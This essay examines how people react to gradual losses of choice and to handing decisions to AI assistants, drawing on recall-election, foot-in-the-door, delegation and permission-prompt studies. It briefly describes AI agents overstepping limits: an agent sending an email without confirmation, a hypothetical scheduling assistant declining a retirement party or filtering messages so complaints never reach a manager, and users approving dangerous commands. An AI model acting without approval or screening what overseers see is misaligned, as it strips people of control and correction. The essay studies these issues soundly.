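Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, used a longer series and many more participants. In January 2024, Yeung had 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor who belonged to their own party and shared their policy views. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, Yeung asked participants whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which can end an official's term early.

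Three of the four groups read about the same six undemocratic acts. People in an earlier survey had judged the mildest to be barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities that help run elections, and the worst to be a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission. One group saw the acts from mildest to worst, another from worst to mildest, and the third in a mixed order. The fourth group read about a governor who did six controversial but democratic things, such as vetoing a bill.

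| Share who had voted for removal at least once | Mildest act first | Worst act first |
|---|---|---|
| After one act | 30% | 52% |
| After two acts | 46% | 68% |
| After all six | about 81% | about 81% |

The order of the acts affected when people turned against the governor, but not how many eventually did. At any given step, people who had not yet voted for removal were 32% more likely to do so if the acts ran from worst to mildest than if they ran from mildest to worst. The mixed order was about as safe for the governor as the order from mildest to worst. So a governor who wants to avoid removal may not need to escalate carefully, as long as they don't start with the worst act.

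The worst-first group's votes also provide some evidence that people add acts together. A third of the people who let the first act pass voted for removal after the second, though anyone judging each act separately should have tolerated the milder acts after tolerating the worst. They may have been keeping a running total, as Yeung suggests some people do. Or they may have disagreed about which act was worse, since the average ratings ran only from 50 to 68 on a 0-to-100 scale.

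Some of the votes had little to do with democracy. About 60% of those who read about the merely controversial governor also voted for removal at least once, so part of the rise over six steps comes from giving people six chances to vote for removal.

This experiment tests the order of the acts rather than their speed, because nobody saw all six at once. The respondents also lost no freedom of their own, and they could always vote the governor out. More importantly, they read about fifteen months of acts in a few minutes. Their expectations had almost no time to adjust, so *a* in the calculation above was probably close to zero. A real series spread over years could meet less resistance.

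### Small requests, small exaggerations and small cheats

Psychologists have done more research on whether a small step makes people more willing to accept a larger one. In the best-known study, published by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser in 1966, researchers phoned women in California and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, they asked to send five or six men to each woman's home for two hours to go through the cupboards and list what was in them. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received only the large request. In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly road-safety sign on the front lawn. When this was the only request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

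Later researchers often found this "foot-in-the-door" effect, but it was usually small. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has since found an effect as large as the original. Its own direct replication found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and no significant effect in either country in 2013.

A finding that people do larger favours after small ones doesn't show that they will let someone take more from them. Nobody restricted the women in California. They could refuse the men at the door as easily as the questions about soap, and agreeing was a favour to a stranger. They were more like the worker who switches on one feature after another than the worker with the greyed-out button, although the worker switches on features for their own convenience.

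Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, seemed to offer stronger evidence that people overlook gradual change. In each round, 76 people saw a picture of a jar of pennies worth about $10 and approved or rejected an estimate of its value. In one group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the other, they stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

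These numbers should no longer count as evidence. Many Co-Authors is a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers. Max Bazerman states there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025, he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one study, which did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

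Even sound data would have told us little about losing a freedom, because the participants were judging someone else's honesty and earned 4% of any estimate they approved, minus a $5 fine if a random check caught them approving a bad one. The paper's suggestion that people miss slow changes has some independent support from vision research, where people often fail to notice a picture gradually changing. But someone who misses a slow change in a picture may still notice that they can no longer decline a meeting.

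Welsh and colleagues (2015) studied people's own dishonesty. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems for money over three rounds. In one group, the payment for each correct answer rose each round. Another group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. The rest earned $2.50 per correct answer throughout.

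According to the researchers' figures, quoted by Big Think, half of the gradual group cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60% cheated for $2.50 in the last. Only about 30% of the abrupt group cheated in the last round, a difference of about seven people, given roughly 24 students in each group. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, in which people justify their own bad behaviour to themselves.

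This study tested something even further from a loss of freedom. The gradual group had more and more to gain from cheating, and only their own standard of honesty eroded. They had to excuse their own behavior, while a person whose employer takes away a choice has nothing to excuse. The mechanism might matter more when people give up a choice themselves. Someone who let an assistant answer one awkward email may find it easier to let it answer the next, but Welsh and colleagues did not test anything like that.

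Other research on dishonesty points in both directions. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* describes a bribery game in which some players could offer a public official a large bribe straight away, while others could first offer a small one. More players tried the large bribe when there was no smaller one first. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments on how repeated cheating can turn into continuous cheating. Gradual change made this more likely, and drawing people's attention to their own self-interested actions made it less likely. Small steps may therefore make a large one easier to take in some settings, but none of these studies gives a good estimate of how much small steps would reduce resistance to a loss of freedom.

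### When small losses add up

In the calculation, getting used to a loss means forgetting about it. People may instead stay angry about each step of a gradual loss and become harder to placate each time. This can happen only if the reactance from one step lasts until the next.

The evidence is thin. Bessarabova, in *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure*, tested recycling messages that threatened readers' freedom to different degrees, and concluded that the effects of reactance may not last. But *The reactive spiral* (2024) found preliminary evidence that reactance from one threat can affect a person's response to another, even if the two threats are unrelated. Sharon and Jack Brehm had thought in 1981 that this would happen only with related threats. A worker who is still annoyed about a new parking rule might therefore react more strongly to a change in the calendar.

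Both findings could be right if reactance carries over for a while and then fades. In that case, an employer who makes two changes in a week would face anger from both, while one who waits months before the second might face anger only from that one. Spacing out the changes would then help the employer by giving expectations time to fall and anger time to fade.

A grievance can also outlast the anger. The worker may feel calm about each of the twelve steps and still remember them all, as some of Yeung's respondents may have kept count of the governor's acts. The worker can then react strongly to another small step, because they are reacting to the whole series. An employer who sees only the last step may think the worker is overreacting to a five-point change.

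Poland may be an example of such a late reaction. The Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 and gradually weakened democratic checks on the government. Yeung notes that voters did not punish the party's ally, President Andrzej Duda, in the 2020 election, but removed the party from government at the next parliamentary election, in 2023, with a record turnout. *No Need for Revenge*, by Frederiksen, Willer and Petersen, describes that result as a shock win for the opposition after eight years of democratic backsliding. However, people vote for many reasons, so the result alone cannot show that Poles were reacting to the accumulated changes rather than to prices or the party's latest policies.

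Late resistance may also fail. Yeung notes that voters in Turkey punished the ruling party in the 2019 Istanbul mayoral election after it had tried to undermine democracy, but did not remove President Erdoğan in a later presidential election. In Yeung's experiment, the recall vote was always available, so people who turned against the governor at the sixth step could do as much about it as people who did so at the first. Outside the experiment, an early step may take away the means of resisting a later one. If the scheduling assistant starts by filtering the manager's messages, a complaint about its twelfth feature may never reach the manager.

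People find it harder to get used to a loss when they have a record of what they started with. Suppose the faster-adjusting worker has lost all sixty points and feels a gap of just under ten. A colleague then finds an old screenshot of the calendar from when the worker arranged every meeting. If the worker goes back to expecting what they had then, the gap jumps to sixty, the same as if the employer had just taken all sixty points at once.

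However, people can know they used to have a freedom without believing they still have a right to it. The worker may look at the screenshot with some nostalgia and go back to work. An employment contract that says staff arrange their own meetings would probably do more to restore the expectation, because it states what the worker is entitled to now.

An organisation can also keep the record on people's behalf. Stockholm's drivers underestimated how much they had cut their driving, but traffic counts recorded the actual reduction. A staff association could list each year which decisions employees make for themselves and compare that list with one made before the software arrived. It would need to use the original list every time, because if it compared each month only with the month before, it would find twelve separate losses of five points and might never object.

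## Does handing over decisions for convenience feel like losing a freedom?

The employer in the sixty-point example takes freedom away from the worker, but the worker with the scheduling assistant chooses to turn on each feature and is glad of the time it saves.

Reactance theory gives little reason to expect resistance from this worker. The worker chooses who books the meetings, and so uses one freedom while handing over another. The change immediately saves perhaps half an hour a week, so it looks like a gain. And because there is an off switch, the worker can think of the freedom as unused rather than lost, much as people who hire a cleaner don't usually feel they have lost the freedom to clean.

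All of this depends on what the worker believes. A worker who thinks the off switch will always be there has no loss to react to, even if the company plans to remove it next month. The choice to hand over decisions may also be less free than it looks if the worker tapped "yes" on the software's fourth prompt in a week rather than going into the settings to find the feature. That fourth prompt might itself provoke some reactance.

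### The option you turn down

Even a free choice can arouse some reactance, because choosing one option means giving up another. The rejected option should then become more attractive, as the missing record did. A worker about to let the assistant decline invitations may suddenly feel that turning down dull meetings was enjoyable.

Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the opposite, because people can justify a free choice by liking what they chose more and the alternative less. Both predictions could be right if the rejected option becomes more appealing as people commit, then less appealing once they are living with the choice.

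An off switch should weaken both effects. A worker who can go back tomorrow has not really rejected anything and has little to justify. The worker would probably hesitate more if the company required signing up for a year and deleting the old calendar than if it offered a free trial. The easy exit therefore removes the one moment when reactance theory predicts second thoughts.

### What is it worth to decide for yourself?

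A worker might miss choosing meetings even if the assistant chooses equally good ones. Economists have tried to measure how much people value the choice itself. This is difficult because people who keep a decision usually also expect a better result from making it themselves.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had people choose projects. They compared what the possible payoffs were worth to a person who kept the right to decide and to one who gave it up. Someone who keeps the right even though the payoffs from giving it up are worth more to them must value deciding for some other reason, as the large majority of participants did. Since the choices affected other people as well as the person deciding, some participants may have been enjoying power over others rather than independence.

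Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, avoided this problem by letting people decide only about their own money. Participants, mostly students, looked briefly at ten quiz questions they would answer later and ten that a partner would answer, and estimated the chance that each answer would be right. They then made a series of bets, each time choosing whether to receive $20 if they got one of their own questions right or $20 if their partner got one of theirs right.

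Based on their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of these choices if they had cared only about money. They actually did so in 64.9%. Because the researchers had asked for the estimates beforehand, overconfidence can't explain the gap. The average participant gave up 8–15% of the expected winnings to rely on their own answer.

In a working-paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) put the average premium at $0.62 to $1.19. That is like accepting a three to six percentage point lower chance of winning a $20 prize. But participants varied widely. The most common premium was zero, a little over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to depend on their partner.

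These participants were paying for control in the sense of difference-making, since the money depended on what they did. Freundt, Herz and Kopp isolated choice-making instead in *Choosing (not) to choose*, published in June 2026. They first asked each person to choose between pairs of lotteries until they found two that the person liked about equally. They then asked what the person would pay to choose between those two rather than let someone else choose. Choosing had no practical benefit, since the person considered neither lottery better.

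Of 1,422 people offered a choice in a lottery, 53.8% would pay to choose for themselves, 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose, and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. On average, those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value to do so, and those who wanted someone else to choose would give up 9%. Averaged across everyone, choosing was worth about 5% of the expected value. People's answers to standard questionnaires on the desire for control did not predict what they would pay, so asking workers how much they value control may reveal little about what they would give up for it.

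The average premium fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, though 46.7% of people would still pay something. Part of what people dislike may therefore be having another person choose for them. If workers see a scheduling assistant as more like a coin than a colleague, they may let it make decisions they would refuse to give the central office.

### Reasons to give a decision away

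More than a quarter of the people in that experiment would pay not to choose. Saving effort is unlikely to be the main reason, because they only had to pick one of two lotteries. Regret may be a better explanation, because people have less reason to blame themselves for a losing lottery if someone else picked it. Freundt and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which some people preferred to leave such choices to a random device, even at a cost. Another possible explanation, from one of those studies, is that some people simply like to randomize.

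People also delegate to avoid blame. Owens and colleagues cite four studies from 2010 and 2011 in which people used a go-between to shift blame for a harmful decision. A worker who finds it awkward to turn down a colleague may be happy for the assistant to do it, because the colleague can then be annoyed with the software.

A person's motive for delegating a decision affects when they will want it back. People who delegate to save effort should want the decision back once the results are bad enough to justify the work of making it themselves, but those who delegate to avoid blame may want it back least when things go wrong, because that is when there is blame to avoid.

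### What people would hand to AI

Most research on delegation was done with human partners or random devices, but three studies from 2026 asked about AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine everyday tasks from a list of 45 and said how much of each they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Most answers fell somewhere in between, but in 16% people wanted AI to do none of the task and in 15% all of it.

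On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (everything), the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). It was lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were for no AI.

People who wanted at least some automation described how the AI should do the task. In 77% of the descriptions for scheduling appointments, people wanted the AI to carry out the task itself. One person wanted it to find suitable times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for arrangements in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. But across all tasks, only 8.8% of descriptions explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. Others may have taken a final say for granted, or they may not have thought about it, in which case they might not notice if an update removed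 it.

The survey asked how much people worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did the task, which was the closest it came to asking whether they would feel less free. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with wanting only 0.08 points less automation, while each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with wanting 0.47 points more. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to hand over more of it. Delegating may make people more willing to delegate, or they may first try AI on tasks they don't mind losing.

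The tasks in that survey were hypothetical. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their actual jobs. Three language models classified 1,535 written answers by the most autonomy each one would allow, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models.

In 74% of answers, developers let AI do no more than produce work that took effect only after they approved it. In another 10%, AI could decide, but the developer could step in to stop it. In the remaining 16%, AI could go ahead with little or no human involvement. The developers were most protective of design and planning, and of work such as mentoring, learning and communicating with clients, where they typically allowed AI only to make suggestions.

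Developers were less willing to let AI decide on tasks they identified with (22% lower odds per standard deviation of identification) and more willing when a task was demanding (20% higher odds per standard deviation of demands). The effect of demands fits the idea that people delegate to save effort. But one developer who said they loved coding wrote that "there is simply too much work to do" to keep doing it personally. By the definitions above, this is closer to resignation than to willing delegation, because the developer is giving up something they would like to keep.

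Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. This seems to contradict the research on blame, since accountable people have the most to gain from shifting it. But delegating a decision protects people from blame only if the blame shifts too, and a developer who approves AI-written code is still responsible for it. As one developer wrote about code review, "marking my approval puts my name on it".

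### An adviser or a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) recorded both what people said they wanted and what they did when they could delegate. In groups of three, 243 people played three bargaining games, trading coloured chips for a small cash bonus. In one game, an AI adviser recommended moves, which players could accept or change. In another, a coach commented on moves they had drafted. In the third, a delegate made the move for them, and they could not change or veto it. All three used the same AI model, and on every turn players could choose to play without it.

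| | Would choose it for another game | Used it for this share of their offers |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% |
| Coach | 15% | 43% |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% |
| No AI | 21% | – |

More than twice as many people preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate. Some who preferred the adviser said they liked keeping control, while those who preferred the delegate often said it made things easier. Yet when the delegate was the only help available, players used it almost as often as they had used the adviser. Someone who slightly prefers an adviser may still choose a delegate over no help. The results suggest that people will hand over decisions under an arrangement they wouldn't have picked.

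The time limit may also have narrowed the gap in use. Players had 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI, which left less time to read the adviser's recommendation.

Players did not always use the control the adviser gave them. Of those who asked it for an offer, about 71% submitted its recommendation unchanged. In the delegate games, players let the AI make 49% of their offers but only 26% of their yes-or-no replies to other people's offers. This resembles the developers who let AI do the work but approve it themselves, although players may also have kept the replies because saying yes or no takes less effort than making an offer.

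Groups with access to the delegate earned more than groups in an earlier study that had no AI, while groups with the adviser did not. But the delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = .10). If the advantage is real, the players who preferred the adviser were accepting a worse result to keep control, much like the people who bet on their own quiz answers.

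### Reversible on paper

Players in the bargaining game could take back control on the next turn without penalty. Outside the laboratory, resuming control often becomes harder the longer someone delegates.

One reason is lost skill. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers may keep their job titles but lose the ability to follow the work they approve, leaving them with a veto in name only. They add that if AI does the entry-level work, junior developers may never acquire the judgement that oversight requires. They base these warnings on earlier research and did not measure any loss of skill themselves. The worker with the calendar may lose more mundane knowledge, such as which client hates Friday meetings or how long the monthly review really takes.

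After eighteen months, the assistant also holds hundreds of small preferences and exceptions that the worker has never written down anywhere else. To switch, the worker would have to reconstruct them or do without.

Other people may also have come to rely on the new arrangement. Suppose the worker used to arrange twelve meetings a week at four minutes each, or 48 minutes a week, before the assistant took over. Now colleagues' assistants deal directly with the worker's assistant, and nobody keeps a calendar that others can easily read. To arrange a meeting by hand, the worker has to write to everyone and wait for replies, which takes 15 minutes of work per meeting. Taking the job back would therefore take three hours a week instead of the original 48 minutes.

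Workers could always turn their assistants off, but each colleague who adopted one made it slightly harder for everyone else to stop using theirs. None of them had to intend this or know about it. A worker who checked only whether the off switch was still there would conclude that nothing had changed.

### The day the worker wants control back

The worker learns that the assistant declined an invitation to a close colleague's retirement party because the party clashed with a budget review. The worker decides to take back control of the calendar and opens the settings.

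If the switch is gone, the situation is much like the greyed-out edit button. The company or the software maker has removed a freedom the worker was still counting on, so the worker has someone to be angry with and something specific to demand. The worker may be angrier for having agreed to the assistant partly because there was a way to opt out. Some smart thermostat owners were similarly surprised when their energy company locked the controls on a hot day.

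If the worker can still turn the assistant off, they do, and they feel better for a day or two. Then the emails start, and by the following Wednesday the worker has missed one meeting and double-booked another, and two colleagues have asked when the assistant will be back.

Reactance is still possible, but its target is less clear. If the manager orders the worker to turn the assistant on again, the manager is an obvious target. Colleagues are a more awkward target, because they are putting pressure on the worker but have done only what the worker did. If nobody says anything and the worker gets tired of the emails, there is no one to blame except perhaps the software maker. In Brehm's theory, an impersonal obstacle can also arouse reactance, but the worker can't appeal to it or complain to anyone who could remove it.

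The worker may instead blame themselves, because they agreed to every feature. That seems more likely to make them feel regret than demand the freedom back. And if they conclude "I'm no good at organizing things any more", the 1978 theory of helplessness suggests that their passivity may spread to other parts of the job.

Timing matters as much as blame. According to motivational intensity theory, reactance should be strongest when taking decisions back has become hard but still looks worthwhile. The worker finds out how hard it is only by trying, and has no reason to try before missing the party. By then it may no longer look worth the effort, and the worker may go from not minding to giving up with hardly any resistance in between.

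An easier way to regain control would be to keep the assistant but have it ask before it declines anything, as the person in the survey wanted for appointments. This would take perhaps a minute a day, require nothing from colleagues, and might have kept the worker from missing the retirement party. But it restores control only if the worker reads the requests, and after a few weeks of sensible suggestions the worker may approve them all without looking.

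## How do people respond when automated systems make more of their decisions?

A worker who approves all of an AI assistant's requests without looking still has the final say but no longer uses it. Most experiments on automated decisions measure people's first reactions, before habits like this can form. A few newer studies and AI companies' records show what people do once they are used to the system.

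### A T-shirt and a thermostat

In *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit*, a 2025 preprint, 137 people shopped online for a T-shirt with an AI budget app. Depending on the person, the app either did not influence their choice, nudged it, or restricted it reversibly, irreversibly or covertly. Participants reported their reactions right after shopping, and again after reading about AI-supported decisions and how paternalistic they can be. The researchers conclude that people may struggle to muster reactance, which they call a natural protective mechanism, against highly paternalistic AI.

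The design supports a narrower claim. Brehm's theory would predict no reactance in the covert group at first, because these people had no loss to notice. A real deficit would mean that people felt no reactance even when they saw that they had lost a choice they cared about. The group with an open but irreversible restriction comes closer to testing this, but an app that stops someone overspending on a T-shirt may seem helpful. If people reacted more strongly the second time, they may have inferred from the text about paternalism that they were supposed to.

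The study was also small, with about 27 people per group, and the abstract gives no effect sizes. So it is reasonable to conclude that people can fail to notice a restriction, or not mind it, when the stakes are low, but it would be a stretch to say that AI disables their ability to resist.

Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023), in *Don't touch that dial*, found clear signs of reactance in a larger experiment. They asked 500 Americans to imagine a smart thermostat from their utility company and give the range of temperatures they liked in winter. Participants then read a notification about a new setting, either within their range or two degrees below it. The notification used the word "might", "has", "will" or "must", and some participants also saw the current weather. Participants gave all their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

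| Word in the notification | Felt threat to freedom | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| "Might" | 2.21 | 1.37 |
| "Has" | 2.46 | 1.50 |
| "Will" | 2.63 | 1.64 |
| "Must" | 3.03 | 2.00 |

Only "must" differed reliably from the other words, and even people who read it were not very angry on average. Unwanted temperatures and missing weather information each raised anger and negative thoughts by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

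However, although people objected to the tone of "must", it did not make them significantly less willing to accept the new temperature. They were least willing to accept an unwanted temperature when the notification left out the weather (2.82). When it included the weather, their willingness rose to 3.46, not far below the average of about 3.7 for temperatures they liked. This is a large effect for a weak explanation, since the notification gave only the outdoor temperature, humidity and wind speed, and people had to work out for themselves why the house should be colder.

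Nobody in this experiment got cold, and each person reacted to a single notification. Someone whose thermostat overrides their settings every evening in January might get used to it or might remove the thermostat.

Explaining an automated system's suggestions doesn't always make people feel more autonomous. Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, showed 328 people videos of someone using eight everyday apps. Explanations made no reliable difference to perceived autonomy overall, though they raised it by about half a point out of five for car navigation. Drawing attention to the AI made no difference either, but this was a weak test because most people already assumed the apps used AI. In Margondai, Willox and colleagues' *The Transparency Paradox* (2026), detailed explanations of AI recommendations lowered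 perceived autonomy among 557 business students.

These results may be compatible. A reason can make an imposed change seem less arbitrary, as with the thermostat. But when people are supposed to decide for themselves, a full argument for one option may make them feel there is nothing left to decide.

### Who starts it, and what people lose

A worker who turns on a feature may react differently from one whose software turns it on. Adam and colleagues compared delegation started by the user with delegation started by the technology. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) summarizes the results: people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, while delegation started by the system could trigger reactance. Sankaran and colleagues cite a similar finding that digital assistants aroused more reactance when the assistant began the interaction.

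This fits reactance theory, and it means a company can avoid much of the reactance by getting workers to switch on the assistant's new feature themselves, even though the feature takes over the same decisions when the software maker switches it on.

The kind of loss people mind also depends on the task. Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, developed separate questionnaires for these two losses, which earlier research had not separated. They then surveyed people about self-driving cars and technology that shops on its own. Loss of autonomy mattered more to people's acceptance of automated shopping, and loss of personal control mattered more to their acceptance of self-driving cars.

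Chen and colleagues' explanation is that driving is mainly useful, whereas shopping has personal meaning. A passenger may not care who chooses the lane but still want to be able to stop the car. A shopper may regret not having picked a jacket that the software bought, even if they can return it. On a calendar, setting the time of a budget review is more like driving, and deciding whose party to attend is more like shopping. An off switch would address the passenger's concern better than the shopper's, because it lets the worker stop the assistant but gives them no part in the choices it has already made.

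The two surveys had different participants and covered only two technologies, so something else about cars and shops could explain the difference, such as the risk that a bad lane change kills someone.

### Does the feeling of lost autonomy last?

Francis Xavier's doctoral thesis from the University of Vienna, *The Human Factor in AI Integration* (2025), examines how people's sense of autonomy at work changes as they use AI. In a comparison of professionals in Britain and Mexico, using AI support for the first time slightly raised their sense of autonomy. In a second study, which followed people over several sessions, their sense of autonomy dipped early on, especially among men, then recovered as they got used to the AI.

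The recovery has at least two possible explanations. People may have learned to make the AI do what they wanted, and so regained some control, or they may have come to expect less, like the worker in the sixty-point example. Autonomy ratings would rise in either case. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure how much the results still depended on what the person did.

People may also come to expect the help. Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2026), in *A Human-in-Control Model*, describe how workers adjust their sense of personal control when their situation encourages them to delegate to AI, and how they feel deprived when it stops them from delegating as they would like. So after eighteen months with the assistant, the worker might react more strongly to a ban on using it than to its next new feature. Reactance theory can explain this, because the worker now expects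 to be free to hand over the calendar.

### The email that went without asking

Pochampally and colleagues studied a different reaction, which they call delegation regret. It occurs when people think an AI agent did a task well enough but wish it had not acted without their approval. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, in sessions of about 45 minutes. They rated each of five tasks from 1 to 5.

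| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. Another wrote that "it was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf".

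The assignment had the highest stakes, but the students trusted the agent about as much with it as with planning their week. Pochampally and colleagues think this is because the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, whereas the email reached another person and could not be unsent. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the students' discomfort with it may have been about its quality.

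Despite their regret, none of the 20 students ruled out using the agent, though 9 would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. Fifteen wanted previews, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required users to approve each action by hand under its default settings, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder reports that this share rose with experience, to over 40% by roughly 750 sessions.

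Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. Many seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. This takes less work, but it fails if the agent does something irreversible before the user notices.

Anthropic sees the gradual change as a sign of growing trust, but says some users may just have been setting up the product the way they preferred. The figures could also reflect which users stay, since people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach their 750th session.

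Later data suggest that many users find the prompts a nuisance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands, and 62% had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Yet when the agent presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They had little interest in supervising the agent's execution of a task, but still wanted to decide what it should do.

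Any reactance these users felt may have been towards the prompts. The software maker meant the prompts to keep people in control, but they interrupt people in the middle of a project, and users can get rid of them with one click.

### When is it reasonable to check less?

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If only one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four things, namely the chance of an error (*p*), the chance that the check catches it (*d*), the loss the check would then prevent (*L*), and the cost of checking (*c*). A check pays for itself if

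p × d × L > c

Suppose the scheduling assistant asks for approval before it declines an invitation, and one suggestion in 100 is wrong. The worker takes 12 seconds to read a request and catches 80% of errors by doing so. Each missed error takes an hour of apologies and rearranging to fix. Reading a request therefore saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.48 minutes, which is more than the 0.2 minutes it takes. If the assistant improves until only one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong, reading saves only about 0.05 minutes and is no longer worth the time.

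Some invitations are still worth checking, even with the better assistant. If wrongly declining a retirement party is ten times as bad as wrongly declining an ordinary meeting, reading the party invitation saves 0.48 minutes' worth of trouble. So as an assistant becomes more reliable, it makes sense to check less overall but keep checking decisions that matter most or can't be undone. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted something similar.

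People are justified in relying on an automated system when the remaining checks aren't worth the effort and they have good evidence of this. They aren't justified if they check less for some other reason, such as boredom, habit or the system's confident tone, or if their evidence comes from a different sort of task. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Biswas and colleagues in which people carried their expectations of a multi-purpose AI system from one task to the next and revised them cautiously. A worker makes this mistake by trusting an AI assistant to decline invitations because it is good at finding meeting rooms.

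If the worker approves requests without reading them, *d* in the formula is zero and the check is worth nothing, however serious the error. The worker would do better to read the requests, or to switch them off and know that nobody is checking.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

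Fifty harmless commands in a row gave the testers little evidence that the commands were safe. If one command in 17 were dangerous, a run of 50 safe ones would still happen about 5% of the time. A careful person could have relaxed a little after 50 prompts, but not enough to approve an obviously dangerous command.

In the testers' defence, none of their own files were at stake in the test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check. In August 2026, it made that check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users could switch back, but those who had never chosen a setting handed another decision to an automated system without doing anything.

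### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people check an AI's answers when they have enough information to do so. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, including puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions.

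In the first experiment, people who could use the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. According to Ars Technica's report, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

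Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool for one step, such as a multiplication, but stay in control of the reasoning.

The results don't show that consulting the chatbot was a mistake. If it is right with probability *q*, access to it changes a person's accuracy by 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points on average. This is positive whenever *q* is above 0.375, so even a chatbot that was wrong 60% of the time would improve people's accuracy on average. Most of them had probably used chatbots that answer such questions well, and had no reason to suspect that the researchers had tampered with this one.

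Their reliance was unjustified in a narrower sense, because at least some of them could have caught the errors. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the third experiment, in which half of 450 people could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned straight away whether each answer was right. That group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% among those without the bonus and feedback. Although they had a reason to check and could see that the chatbot made mistakes, they still failed to reject more than half of its bad advice.

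AI advice may also make people less likely to notice when they don't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate. Someone who would have looked up an answer or asked a colleague may accept the AI's answer instead and never learn that they needed help.

Reliance that is justified today can also make later checks less effective. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI cut the time students spent on maths problems but also reduced what they learned from them. The researchers argue that calculators left the reasoning to the student, whereas generative AI can do the reasoning too. A student who stops working through problems lowers *d* in the formula, and may be unable to spot an error even when they look for one.

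### Advice that people liked and later regretted

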